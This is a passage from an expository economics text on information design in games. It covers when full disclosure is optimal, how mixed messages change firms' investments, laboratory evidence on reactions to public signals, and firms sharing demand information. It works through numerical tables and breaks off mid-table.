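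The public signal reduces Bob's and Carol's expected losses from 1.95 to 0.71 each, because it helps them coordinate. Ann's expected loss rises from 1.30 to 1.80, because Bob's action now contains a lot of public noise and she must either copy that noise or move away from him. The three still gain overall. But if Bob has five followers like Ann, their combined loss of 2.50 slightly exceeds Bob and Carol's combined gain of 2.47. This fits Murayama's general result that public information lowers total welfare only if some people both react very strongly to it and have many others following them.

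Svensson's objection about realistic values also applies here. In the three-person example, Ann can be worse off only if private signals are more than about four times as precise as the public one. Murayama suggests that such harm is most likely in markets where dealers trade directly with one another, because a small group of closely connected dealers often dominates them.

Market prices are another source of public news about a shared state, but their accuracy depends on how traders use their private information. In *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026), traders have private signals about an asset that is worth the same to all of them, and they submit schedules stating how much they will buy at each price. They have a reason to use their signals too little, because they ignore how trading on a signal makes the price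 more informative for everyone. They also have a reason to use them too much, because errors in their signals move the price and lead other traders to hold the wrong amounts. Pavan and colleagues find that traders rely on their signals too much when they buy less at higher prices, and too little when they buy more. In the beauty contest, by contrast, people always rely too little on private information.

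### Do people overreact in experiments?

Morris and Shin's result depends on people working out how others will respond to the public signal, and what others will expect in turn. Cornand and Heinemann (2013), in *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information in games*, tested this in a laboratory. Their subjects did best by choosing a weighted average of the state and what they expected others to choose. The experiment varied the weight on coordination and measured how strongly subjects reacted to public and private signals.

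If the two signals are equally precise, the equilibrium weight on the public signal in Morris and Shin's model is 1/(2 − r), which is 50% when r = 0, 67% when r = ½ and 80% when r = ¾. On average, Cornand and Heinemann's subjects gave the public signal more weight than the private one, and this weight increased with the importance of coordination but stayed below the equilibrium level. Cornand and Heinemann conclude that subjects underestimate how much a public signal reveals about other people's beliefs.

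In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) let subjects choose how much attention to give their information. Subjects again reacted in the direction theory predicts but less strongly, partly because they gave too little attention to public disclosures and partly because they reasoned only a few steps ahead.

Whether an announcement does harm can depend on how many steps players reason about one another. In the worst case of the earlier example (r = 0.75, p = 1 and α = 0.125), the announcement lowers welfare if players give the public signal a weight above 22%. Players who weight signals by precision alone give it 11%. Someone who expects everyone else to do that chooses 19%. If everyone stops there, welfare is −0.94, slightly better than with no announcement. If everyone takes one more step, the weight is 23% and welfare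 is −1.03, which is worse than with no announcement. Only unlimited reasoning leads to the equilibrium weight of 33% and welfare of −1.33.

Trabelsi describes a less reassuring experiment by Dale and Morgan (2012), in which subjects favoured public information even though it was less precise than their private information, and total welfare fell.

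## Why is full disclosure almost never exactly best when states are private?

When players start with no information and all care about one state, a designer maximising their total payoff should reveal the state for a wide range of values of β, including every positive one. Miyashita and Ui prove that if the players' states differ even slightly, full disclosure is best only when β = 0, so that no player's action affects anyone else.

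The theorem applies whenever each personal state has a part, however small, that the other players' states do not determine. Two farms in the same valley might have returns with a correlation of 0.99 because they share weather. If the farms also affect each other's prices, telling both farmers everything is still not quite the best policy. Miyashita and Ui also let the designer favour some players over others by maximising any weighted sum of payoffs, but no set of positive weights makes full disclosure optimal unless β = 0.

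The optimality condition implies that the best rule is noise-free and state-identifiable. It also implies that the rule is unique, in the sense that every optimal rule produces the same variances and covariances.

### Shared news and news about differences

For two firms, a short calculation shows why even a small difference between the states matters. Let

S = (θ_1 + θ_2)/2 and D = (θ_1 − θ_2)/2.

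S is the part of the news that the firms share, and D is the part that is good for firm 1 and equally bad for firm 2. The two parts are uncorrelated. Any noise-free rule that treats the firms alike leads to investments of the form

σ_1 = gS + hD and σ_2 = gS − hD,

where g is the firms' response to shared news and h is their response to news about differences. The obedience condition becomes

(1 + ρ)g[1 − (1 − β)g] + (1 − ρ)h[1 − (1 + β)h] = 0.

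After one unit of shared news, firm 1's state rises by 1 and its rival invests g more, so the return on firm 1's investment rises by 1 + βg. The first square bracket is this increase minus the g that firm 1 invests. The second bracket is the same calculation for news about differences, when the rival invests h less and firm 1's return rises by only 1 − βh.

Under full disclosure, the firms learn S and D separately, so both brackets must be zero. If firm 1 instead learns only the number gS + hD, it can't tell the two kinds of news apart, so its investment has to match its return only on average across them. The designer can therefore make the firms invest too much after one kind of news, as long as they invest too little after the other.

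Welfare is ½[(1 + ρ)g² + (1 − ρ)h²]. When β = ¼, full disclosure gives g = 1.33 and h = 0.80. If the states are independent, raising g by 0.01 requires lowering h by about 0.01. Since g is larger than h, this exchange raises welfare by about 0.005. With substitutes, h is larger than g, so the opposite exchange raises welfare. The two responses are equal only when β = 0, and a small exchange then gains nothing.

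The same reasoning applies to every correlation ρ below 1. When ρ is close to 1, the firms receive little news about differences, so the designer has little to exchange and gains little. When ρ = 1, the second term disappears, so no exchange is possible.

The obedience condition also shows why noise is useless when states differ. With complements, the most useful noise would move both firms' investments together. One unit of variance from such noise makes the condition as hard to satisfy as one unit from shared news. But shared news, unlike noise, also raises the firms' returns directly. The designer can therefore replace the noise with a stronger response to shared news and still have room to raise welfare further. With substitutes, the designer can replace noise that moves the investments in opposite directions with a stronger response to news about how the states differ.

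### The alignment condition

Miyashita and Ui's theorem also covers designers with other aims. Suppose that the designer's aim is quadratic and depends on the players' actions and on how each action moves with that player's own state, but not on how it moves with anyone else's state. The obedience condition makes it possible to rewrite any such aim in terms of actions alone, as

Σ v_ii Var(σ_i) + Σ v_ij Cov(σ_i, σ_j),

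where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different players. The numbers v_ij form the designer's matrix. The players' matrix is Q, which in the investment model has 1 on the diagonal and −βg_ij elsewhere. When every v_ii is positive and each state has a component of its own, full disclosure is optimal if and only if the designer's matrix is positive semidefinite and

v_ij/v_ii = q_ij/q_ii for every pair of different players.

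The two matrices must be identical after each row is divided by its diagonal entry. For utilitarian welfare, every v_ii is 1 and every v_ij is zero, because welfare depends only on the variances. The condition then requires every q_ij to be zero, which rules out any interaction between players.

For two identical firms, let v_11 = v_22 = 1 and let c be the weight on the covariance between their actions. Full disclosure of private states is optimal only if c is exactly −β, or −0.25 when β = ¼. At that value, the designer's objective is twice the game's potential. If the firms share one state, Miyashita and Ui's formulas imply that full disclosure is optimal for every c above about −0.54. A small change in the designer's objective therefore always changes the best rule when states are private, but usually doesn't when the state is shared.

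The reason lies in the number of equations. For two identical firms, the optimality condition derived earlier is

(λ − 1)σ_1 − λβσ_2 = ½λθ_1.

With separate states, the coefficients on θ_1 and θ_2 must each match. Let firm 1's investment be aθ_1 + bθ_2. The right-hand side doesn't contain θ_2, so the equation for the θ_2 coefficients is (λ − 1)b = λβa. Under full disclosure b = βa, so unless β is zero, this would require λ − 1 = λ, which is impossible. With a shared state, the two equations merge into one, which some value of λ satisfies.

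Miyashita and Ui's condition for no disclosure is the same whether the states are shared or private. In a complete network of n players, each with weight v on the variance of their action, no disclosure is optimal if c lies between v and −v/(n − 1). This requires v to be zero or negative, so it applies to designers who dislike variation. With two players and v = −1, for example, the designer should reveal nothing for any c between −1 and 1.

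One-way links make full disclosure even harder to justify. Suppose firm 2's investment affects firm 1's return, but not the reverse. Then q_12 is nonzero and q_21 is zero. The designer's matrix is symmetric, so v_12 and v_21 must be equal and cannot match both q_12 and q_21. No designer with this kind of objective and positive weights on both variances would therefore choose full disclosure.

### Do fully informed players react too much?

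Miyashita and Ui's intuition for their result is that full disclosure lets players infer one another's states and "adjust their actions excessively", so that their actions become misaligned with their own states. The theorem itself shows that full disclosure is not optimal, but it does not determine whether players react too much or too little.

Two firms with independent states provide a simple test. Write firm 1's investment as σ_1 = aθ_1 + bθ_2 and firm 2's as σ_2 = bθ_1 + aθ_2. If the intuition is right, b should be smaller under the best rule than under full disclosure. Let x = b/a. Obedience requires

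a = 1/(1 + x² − 2βx),

and welfare, which equals a² + b², is

(1 + x²)/(1 + x² − 2βx)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives x + x³ = 2β. Under full disclosure, x = β. The table compares the two rules when β = ¼. Its last row shows what a planner would do if they could set both investments directly.

| Rule | Firm 1's response to θ_1 (a) | Firm 1's response to θ_2 (b) | Informativeness (s_1) | Welfare |
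|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm learns its own state | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Full disclosure | 1.07 | 0.27 | 94% | 1.209 |
| Best information structure | 1.03 | 0.44 | 85% | 1.260 |
| Planner sets investments | 1.33 | 0.67 | 80% | 1.333 |

The best rule makes firm 1 respond more strongly to firm 2's state and slightly less to its own. This moves investments further from the firms' own states, and the average squared difference between σ_1 and θ_1 rises from 0.08 to 0.19. Fully informed firms therefore react too little to each other's states, contrary to the intuition.

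The result holds for any β between 0 and 1, because β + β³ is less than 2β and the solution for x must therefore be larger than β. When β is small, x³ is negligible and the best b is close to 2β, compared with about β under full disclosure. At β = 0.1, the two values are 0.19 and 0.10.

With substitutes, the numbers are the same except that b is negative. When β = −¼, a firm cuts its investment by 0.27 under full disclosure for each unit of good news about its rival, and by 0.44 under the best rule. The pattern is the same for three firms that all affect one another, with independent states and β = −⅓. Each firm's response to a rival's state is −0.30 under full disclosure and −0.40 under the best rule.

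With complements, the benefit to firm 2 that firm 1 ignores is largest when firm 2 invests heavily, which is mostly when θ_2 is high. A planner would therefore want firm 1 to invest more when θ_2 is high (see the planner's row). The best information structure moves firm 1 in that direction and captures about two fifths of the welfare difference between full disclosure and the planner's choice.

Splitting welfare into the potential and the ignored effect gives the same answer. Under these rules, the expected potential equals a, which is highest under full disclosure, so a small increase in x from that point barely lowers it. Unless β is zero, the ignored effect, 2βab, has no peak there and rises in proportion to the increase in x.

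Full disclosure is not exactly best in this example, but it is always close. The best rule raises welfare above the full-disclosure level by 0.9% when β = 0.1, 4.2% when β = 0.25, 7.5% when β = 0.5 and 2.4% when β = 0.9. For two firms with independent states, the largest gain over the whole range of β from −1 to 1 is about 7.5%. By comparison, telling each firm only its own state loses 17% of the welfare from full disclosure at β = 0.25 and 55% at β = 0.5. A designer who cannot work out the best mixture of the two states would therefore do better to reveal both to each firm than to tell each firm only its own.

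### How one mixed message changes a firm's response

The designer cannot order firm 1 to invest more when firm 2 has good news. But the designer can send firm 1 a single number that combines news about the two states. When β = ¼, the best messages are

m_1 = θ_1 + 0.42θ_2 and m_2 = θ_2 + 0.42θ_1.

Suppose firm 1's state is at its average of zero and firm 2's is 1. Firm 1 receives the message 0.42, which could mean moderately good news about its own state, very good news about firm 2's, or some combination. Its best estimates are 0.36 for θ_1 and 0.15 for θ_2. It expects firm 2 to invest 0.31, so it expects a return of 0.36 + ¼ × 0.31 = 0.44 and invests that amount. Under full disclosure, it would have known its own state was zero and invested only 0.27.

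If the states are reversed, so that θ_1 is 1 and θ_2 is 0, firm 1's message is 1. It estimates θ_1 at 0.85 and θ_2 at 0.36, and invests 1.03. This is too little, because its actual return is 1.11. In the first case its actual return was 0.26, so it invested too much. These errors offset each other on average, so the firm is willing to follow the recommendation.

Neither firm is deceived. Both know how the designer calculates the messages, and both draw the correct conclusions from what they hear.

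With substitutes, the designer subtracts the other firm's state instead of adding it. When β = −¼, firm 1 receives θ_1 − 0.42θ_2. A high θ_2 lowers this signal, which firm 1 interprets partly as bad news about its own state, so it invests less and leaves its rival more room to expand.

When β = ¼, mixing the states raises g (shared news) from 1.33 to 1.47 and lowers h (news about differences) from 0.80 to 0.60. When β = −¼, mixing the states lowers g from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises h from 1.33 to 1.47.

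A similar mechanism appears when the goal is to find how volatile an economy can be. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris's *Information and volatility* studies people who face both individual and economy-wide shocks. It finds that total activity varies most under a noise-free information structure in which people confuse the two kinds of shock and react too strongly to the economy-wide ones. The paper relates this to Robert Lucas's 1972 model, in which producers cannot tell a change in demand for their own goods from a change in the general price level.

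In the investment model, for example, suppose that β = 0, the states are independent, and the designer wants the firms' total investment to vary as much as possible. Under full disclosure, each firm invests its own state, and the total has a variance of 2. If firm 1 instead receives θ_1 + 0.41θ_2 and firm 2 receives θ_2 + 0.41θ_1, the variance rises to 2.91. Each firm's response to shared news increases from 1 to 1.21, while its response to news about differences falls from 1 to 0.50. Each firm's payoff falls because, with β = 0, it has no reason to react to the other's state.

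When β = ¼, by contrast, mixed messages that maximise welfare leave both firms better off. Each expects to earn 0.63, compared with 0.60 under full disclosure. But either firm would gain by secretly learning more. If firm 1 learned both states while firm 2 continued to follow its recommendation, firm 1 would expect to earn 0.65. If both firms learned both states and each knew that the other had too, each would expect to earn 0.60, as under full disclosure.

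### When the overreaction explanation is right

Players can overreact to one another's states if they value coordination more than the designer does. To see this, give two players the payoff

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ_i)² − r(a_i − a_j)²,

where the states are again independent with variance 1. Each player wants to match their own state and the other player's action, so their best response is

σ_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ_i] + rE_i[σ_j].

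Suppose, as in Morris and Shin's beauty contest, that being close to other people has no social value. The designer then wants only to minimise the average of (a_i − θ_i)², the squared distance between a player's action and their own state. (With only two players, the device that Morris and Shin use to remove this value from total payoffs would remove the players' reason to coordinate as well. Here the players keep that reason, and the designer leaves it out of the criterion.)

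The table shows the results for r = ¼. The last column adds up both parts of a player's loss, as a utilitarian designer would.

| Rule | Response to own state (a) | Response to other's state (b) | Squared distance from own state | Player's full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player learns their own state | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.328 |
| Best for closeness to own states | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.054 | 0.291 |
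| Full disclosure | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| Best for the players' full payoffs | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.219 |

Miyashita and Ui's intuition is correct if the designer wants actions to be close to the players' own states. Full disclosure makes each player move 0.20 towards the other's state, and this designer would prefer no such movement. Telling players only about their own states reduces the squared distance from 0.080 to 0.0625.

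The best rule for this designer still includes a little of the other player's state in each player's message. Players who know only their own state expect the other's action to be at its average, so their response to their own state is only 0.75, while the designer wants 1. The mixed message makes them expect their actions to move together, which raises the response to 0.78. It also makes them respond to the other player's state by 0.07, which the designer doesn't want, but the square of that response adds only 0.005 to the loss.

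This benefit grows with the players' desire to coordinate. The squared distance from the state is r² if players know only their own states and 2r²/(1 + r)² under full disclosure, so full disclosure is better when r is above √2 − 1 (about 0.41). At r = ½, the squared distance is 0.25 if players know only their own states, 0.22 under full disclosure and 0.17 under the best mixed messages. Fully informed players still overreact, because the best size of response to the other's state is about 0.18 and theirs is 0.33.

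In the last row, the designer counts the players' full payoffs. When one player moves closer to the other, both benefit, but the player who moves considers only their own benefit. Fully informed players therefore now react too little to each other's states, as the investing firms did. The players' actions are exactly ¾ of the firms' investments with β = ¼, both under the best rule and under full disclosure.

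### Too much or too little coordination

These examples differ in how a planner would want each player to respond to the other. A planner who could set the actions directly would give weight β* to the other player's action when choosing each player's action. The players themselves give it weight β, which equals r in the coordination game.

| What the designer values | Players' weight (β) | Planner's weight (β*) | Change from full disclosure |
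|---|---|---|---|
| Investment payoffs, complements | 0.25 | 0.50 | Respond more to other's state |
| Investment payoffs, substitutes | −0.25 | −0.50 | Respond more to other's state, in the negative direction |
| Closeness to own states only | 0.25 | 0 | Respond less to other's state |
| Full payoffs in the coordination game | 0.25 | 0.40 | Respond more to other's state |

For two identical players, the calculation with g and h gives a general rule for this pattern. Suppose the designer starts from full disclosure, slightly strengthens the response to shared news, and weakens the response to news about differences by the amount that obedience requires. The designer's objective then changes in proportion to β* − β, so the designer should make this change if β* is larger than β and do the opposite if it is smaller. This rule holds for every correlation below 1 and for every aim that the alignment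 condition covers, provided the planner's problem has a solution for that aim.

If β* equals β, as it does for a team, neither change helps and the alignment condition holds. In the investment model with no extra payoff terms, β* is always 2β, so the two weights are equal only when both are zero.

The comparison between β* and β is the same as Angeletos and Pavan's comparison between the socially optimal degree of coordination, r*, and the actual degree, r. People in their model overreact to errors in public information exactly when r is larger than r*. Their planner takes people's information as given, whereas an information designer chooses the information and leaves its use to the players.

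## How informative should signals be as players put more weight on others' states?

For two firms, the earlier results cover the extreme values of γ. If γ = 0, the firms' states are unrelated and each firm should receive its own mixture of them. If γ = 1, the firms share one state, and the designer should reveal it to both unless β is below −⅓. Most pairs of firms fall between these extremes, but payoffs depend on γ only through the correlation between the personal states, ρ = 2γ/(1 + γ²), so one calculation covers every case. As before, the firms know nothing at the outset and each personal state has mean zero and variance 1.

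### One equation for every correlation

At the optimum, (λ − 1)σ_1 − λβσ_2 = ½λθ_1, and the same equation holds for firm 2 with the indices swapped. Adding the two equations gives the firms' response to shared news, S = (θ_1 + θ_2)/2. Subtracting them gives the response to news about differences, D = (θ_1 − θ_2)/2. The recommendations are σ_1 = gS + hD and σ_2 = gS − hD, where

g = λ/(2[λ(1 − β) − 1]) and h = λ/(2[λ(1 + β) − 1]).

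The multiplier λ therefore determines both weights. Miyashita and Ui derive equivalent weights for complete networks of any size and describe how to find the remaining quantities from five equations in five unknowns. With two firms, substituting g and h into the obedience condition leaves one equation:

(1 + ρ)(2 − λ(1 − β))/(λ(1 − β) − 1)² + (1 − ρ)(2 − λ(1 + β))/(λ(1 + β) − 1)² = 0.

When ρ is below 1, both λ(1 − β) and λ(1 + β) must be above 1. Exactly one value of λ in that range solves the equation, because it is also the value that minimises the dual problem's ceiling on welfare,

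(λ²/8)[(1 + ρ)/(λ(1 − β) − 1) + (1 − ρ)/(λ(1 + β) − 1)].

This expression curves upward and grows without limit at both ends of the range, so it has a single lowest point. Its value there is W, the welfare under the best rule. The informativeness of each firm's recommendation is then s_i = 4W/λ².

Suppose β = −¼ and γ = ½, so that ρ = 0.8 and λ = 2. The responses are then g = ⅔ and h = 2, so the designer recommends (4θ_1 − 2θ_2)/3 to firm 1. Welfare is 0.80, compared with 0.75 under full disclosure, and each recommendation removes 80% of the variance of the firm's own state.

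### Complements

Solving the equation for β = ½ gives the following results. Under full disclosure, g is 2 and h is 0.67 for every γ.

| γ | ρ | λ | g | h | s_i, best rule | s_i, full disclosure | Welfare gain over full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.74 | 2.15 | 0.41 | 68% | 80% | 7.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 3.89 | 2.06 | 0.40 | 83% | 89% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.97 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 94% | 96% | 1.0% |
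| 0.75 | 0.96 | 3.99 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 99% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | – | 100% | 100% | 0 |

As γ rises, each firm should learn more about its own state, and the gain from withholding information shrinks quickly. Once each firm puts half as much weight on the other's state as on its own, a designer who publishes everything loses about 1% of the achievable welfare.

The best rule doesn't approach full disclosure as the states converge, though. The response to differences between the states stays near 0.40, compared with 0.67 under full disclosure. The response under full disclosure therefore remains too strong by about the same amount, but the differences themselves shrink.

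### Why full disclosure doesn't score 100%

A fully informed firm can still score below 100%, because s_i measures only what its action reveals about its own state, and the action also responds to its rival's state. Under full disclosure, the share of the variance of θ_1 that remains after observing σ_1 is

β²(1 − ρ²)/(1 + β² + 2βρ).

This is zero if the firms don't interact or if they share one state. In every other case, s_i is below 100%.

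The comparison between the columns is still fair, because firms told only the actions they would take under full disclosure behave as fully informed firms do. With β = ½ and independent states, the best message removes 68% of a firm's uncertainty about its own state, while the full-disclosure action removes 80%. So only 12 of the 32 percentage points of uncertainty that remain arise because the designer chooses to depart from full disclosure.

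In one set of simulations, Miyashita and Ui place six players in a ring, where each responds to the investments of the next two players clockwise. They plot s_i against the strength of the interaction for several values of ρ. Whenever ρ is below 1, s_i is below 100% unless the players don't interact, and they find the same pattern in other symmetric networks. Their theorem shows that full disclosure is suboptimal, but this pattern alone does not, because s_i would also be below 100% under full disclosure.

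### Substitutes

With β = −½, the results look quite different. Under full disclosure, g is now 0.67 and h is 2.

| γ | ρ | λ | g | h | s_i, best rule | s_i, full disclosure | Welfare gain over full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.74 | 0.41 | 2.15 | 68% | 80% | 7.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 3.46 | 0.41 | 2.37 | 54% | 75% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.03 | 0.43 | 2.94 | 45% | 80% | 29% |
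| 0.75 | 0.96 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 4.90 | 43% | 93% | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | noise | 50% | 100% | 12.5% |

As γ increases, the best signals become less informative until γ is about 0.7, then slightly more informative. Their gain over full disclosure rises and then falls. The gain peaks at about 33% when ρ is roughly 0.93, so full disclosure falls furthest short of the best signals when the states are highly but not perfectly correlated.

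The reason lies in how much of each firm's action variance comes from news about differences. This variation is useful when investments are substitutes because it moves the two firms' investments in opposite directions. It determines the gap between an action's variance and the covariance of the two actions. Ui notes in a 2020 working paper that this gap is zero under full disclosure of a common state.

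Full disclosure produces some of this variation when states differ, but fully informed firms always respond to D by 2, however rare such news becomes. D's contribution to the variance of each action falls from 2.00 at γ = 0 to 0.40 at γ = 0.5 and 0.08 at γ = 0.75. Under the best rule, firms respond more strongly as the differences shrink, so D's contribution falls only from 2.31 to 0.86 and 0.48. To keep firms willing to comply, the designer weakens their response to shared news, since that response mostly causes crowding anyway.

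Suppose the two drilling companies both know both survey results, τ_1 and τ_2, and that γ = ½ and β = −½. A good survey on plot 2 raises the return on plot 1 by half as much as a good survey on plot 1 would. But company 2 also expands, which lowers company 1's return by the same amount. Company 1 therefore ignores its neighbour's survey, and telling each company only its own result would lead to the same investments as telling both companies both results.

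The best rule instead sends company 1 a message proportional to τ_1 − 0.39τ_2, so for a given τ_1, it invests less when its rival's state τ_2 is higher. A company told to invest one unit more raises its estimate of its own state by 0.66. It also expects its rival to invest 0.68 less, which adds 0.34 to its return, so it is willing to invest the extra unit. The message removes 45% of the company's uncertainty about its own state but less than 1% of its uncertainty about its rival's, even though the two states have a correlation of 0.8.

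### When the states are almost identical

As ρ approaches 1, the factor 1 − ρ in the second term of the equation for λ goes to zero, and the equation can still hold in two ways.

The first term may also go to zero. This requires λ to approach 2/(1 − β), which the constraint λ(1 + β) > 1 allows only if β is above −⅓. In that case, the response to shared news approaches its full-disclosure value, 1/(1 − β), and the response to differences approaches 1/(1 + 3β). With β = ½, the response to differences approaches 0.40, the value in the first table.

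If β is below −⅓, λ approaches 1/(1 + β) instead. The denominator of the second term then goes to zero along with 1 − ρ, and h grows without limit. The same cutoff separates full from partial disclosure when the firms share a state.

The next table follows the second case for β = −½. Its last two columns show how much of each action's variance comes from news about differences.

| ρ | g | h | Variance from differences, best rule | Variance from differences, full disclosure |
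|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.96 | 0.45 | 4.9 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 8.5 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 72 | 0.26 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.25 (artificial noise) | 0 |

Suppose ρ = 0.99, θ_1 = 1.07 and θ_2 = 0.93, so that S = 1 and D = 0.07. Fully informed firms would invest 0.81 and 0.53. The best recommendations are 1.07 and −0.12, so the investments differ by almost 1.2 even though the states differ by only 0.14.

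This magnified difference serves the same purpose as the artificial noise used when the states are identical. With identical states, the best recommendations are θ/2 + ε and θ/2 − ε, where ε has variance ¼. When ρ is just below 1, they are very nearly S/2 + hD and S/2 − hD, where hD has a variance just above ¼. D is normally distributed and independent of S, just as ε is independent of θ. It also enters the two recommendations with opposite signs, so it cancels out of total investment. When the states are identical, D is always zero, so the designer has to generate the noise.

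D's one advantage over ε is that a firm with a favourable difference earns a higher return, so news about D gives it a reason to invest even if its rival's plans don't change. At ρ = 0.99, the best rule therefore gives welfare of 0.58, compared with 0.50 when the states are identical. The advantage fades as ρ approaches 1, and welfare falls smoothly towards 0.50.

One measure in Miyashita and Ui's simulations, the share of an action's variance that would remain if all the states were known, makes this transition look more abrupt than it is. For two firms with β = −½, this share is 50% when the states are identical and zero at every lower correlation, because the best rule adds noise only when the states are identical. (One passage of their paper gives the value without noise as 1, but by their definition it is zero.) Yet at ρ = 0.9999, 51% of each action's variance comes from D, and the firms'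 behaviour is almost the same as at ρ = 1. Someone who could observe the investments and S, but not such a small difference between the states, would probably mistake hD for noise.

### How much does full disclosure cost?

The next table shows how much more welfare the best rule achieves than full disclosure for several strengths of interaction.

| β | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 1 |
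|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0 |
| −0.25 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 2.7% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 7.5% | 16% | 29% | 32% | 12.5% |
| −0.75 | 5.4% | 14% | 38% | 97% | 104% |

In all four rows, full disclosure is suboptimal whenever γ is below 1, but replacing it can raise welfare by as little as a fifth of a percent or about double it. A designer therefore needs to know the sign and size of β, because the theorem that full disclosure is never exactly best with private states gives little guidance on its own.

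For β above −⅓, the gain disappears as the states converge. When ρ is close to 1, the gain as a share of welfare under full disclosure is approximately

2β²(1 − β)(1 − ρ)/[(1 + 3β)(1 + β)²].

At ρ = 0.99, the gain is 0.04% for β = ½, and the exact figure for β = −¼ is 0.9%. The gain becomes much larger as β approaches −⅓ because the factor 1 + 3β in the denominator approaches zero.

When β is below −⅓, the gain does not disappear as ρ approaches 1. For β = −½, it is 26% at ρ = 0.99 and 14% at ρ = 0.9999, and it approaches 12.5%. For β = −0.75, it is 127% at ρ = 0.99, which is higher than when the states are identical. Two farms whose returns have a correlation of 0.99 can therefore treat their weather as a shared state if they benefit from each other's expansion, but may lose a lot by doing so if they compete closely.

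Even with mild substitutes, the best level of informativeness does not rise steadily with γ. When β = −¼, the best s_i starts at 85%, falls to about 80% for γ between 0.25 and 0.5, and then climbs to 100%. In these examples, it rises steadily from the start only with complements.

These gains require the designer to choose the right mixture of the two states, and cruder ways of withholding information may not capture them. With β = −½, telling one firm both states and the other nothing always gives welfare of 0.50. At γ = 0.5, this is less than the 0.80 from full disclosure and the 1.03 from the best rule. Informing only one firm beats full disclosure only when ρ is above about 0.97.

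The effect of small differences can be stronger in larger groups. For n firms that all affect one another, the equation for λ becomes

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)(2 − λp)/(λp − 1)² + (n − 1)(1 − ρ)(2 − λq)/(λq − 1)² = 0,

where p = 1 − (n − 1)β and q = 1 + β. Take ten firms with β = −0.1, so that each firm's return falls by 0.9 if all its rivals invest one unit more. If the firms share one state, full disclosure is not quite optimal, but the best rule improves on it by only 0.3%. If their states are independent, the gain is 0.9%. At γ = 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.92, it is 14%.

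The ten-firm case is different because artificial noise can barely keep the firms' actions apart in a large group. Differences between the firms' states are much more effective, since each firm has its own reason to respond to them. Even if full disclosure is nearly optimal for a shared state, it may not be for states that are almost shared.

### Confusing shared and individual news

The best rules for complements closely resemble a noise-free mixture of individual and shared news. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2013) found in *Information, Interdependence, and Interaction* that this mixture makes an economy most volatile.

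The two-firm model shows how close this is to maximising welfare. A designer who wants total investment to vary as much as possible only needs to maximise g. Under the obedience condition, g is largest when h is 1/(2(1 + β)), half its full-disclosure value, whatever the correlation between the states.

| | g, most volatile | g, highest welfare | g, full disclosure | h, most volatile | h, highest welfare | h, full disclosure |
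|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = ½, γ = 0 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| β = ½, γ = 0.5 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| β = −½, γ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| β = −½, γ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.94 | 2.00 |

With complements, the designer who maximises volatility and the one who maximises welfare choose almost the same rule. Both want the firms to mistake some news about their differences for shared news, and a regulator who tried to stabilise total investment would be working against the firms' interests. With substitutes, the designer who maximises volatility strengthens the firms' response to shared news, while the one who maximises welfare weakens it and makes the firms overreact to their differences.

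In the published version of their study, Bergemann and colleagues report that the upper limit on aggregate volatility increases linearly with the variance of individual shocks. The two-firm model behaves similarly when β = 0. If V_S and V_D are the variances of S and D, the firms' average investment can have a variance of at most

¼(√V_S + √(V_S + V_D))².

Each extra unit of V_D raises this limit by between a quarter and a half of a unit, so the increase is only roughly linear. When V_D is zero, the limit equals V_S, the variance of total investment under full disclosure, because without individual shocks the firms have nothing to confuse with shared news.

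## What do models of firms sharing demand and cost information show?

Competing firms often share information about their markets. In the United States, trade associations have published weekly production figures for lumber, coal and steel, and car makers have announced production schedules that rivals can read. In the early 1980s, economists began to ask whether firms gain from sharing information. The answer depended largely on whether the information concerned something the firms had in common. Uncertain market demand is a common value because it affects every firm's profit. A firm's own production cost is a private value unless all firms' costs always move together.

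Most of these models have the same order of events:

1. Each firm commits to reveal its future information to the others or to keep it private.
2. Each firm receives a signal about demand or about its own cost.
3. An outside agency, such as a trade association, passes on whatever the firms have agreed to reveal.
4. The firms choose quantities or prices.

In these models, the firms already hold the information, so the only choice is who else will see it. An information designer, by contrast, starts with players who know nothing and can send each of them any signal. The firms report truthfully to an agency that sends everyone the same data, so it cannot give two firms opposite errors or send one of them a mixture of two states. The firms also decide whether to share, and they don't consider their customers when they do.

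Currarini and Feri's survey, *Information sharing in oligopoly*, distinguishes two ways firms may decide whether to share data. Each firm may choose individually whether to reveal its data, and it sees whatever the others reveal even if it reveals nothing. Or firms may sign an agreement under which a firm sees the others' data only if it reveals its own.

### News about demand

In one example, two firms choose quantities and firm i earns (A − q_1 − q_2)q_i, where A is the level of demand minus the unit cost. This is the investment model with θ = A/2, β = −½ and all payoffs doubled. A has variance 4, so θ has variance 1. Profit here means only the parts that depend on information. Each firm's market research is assumed to remove half of its uncertainty about A, with errors independent across firms.

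The table shows one firm's expected profit. In the middle row, the products differ, so a rival's output lowers a firm's price half as much as the firm's own output does. In the last row, the firms know demand, and each knows its own cost but not its rival's.

| Uncertainty | Neither firm reveals | Only this firm reveals | Only the rival reveals | Both reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
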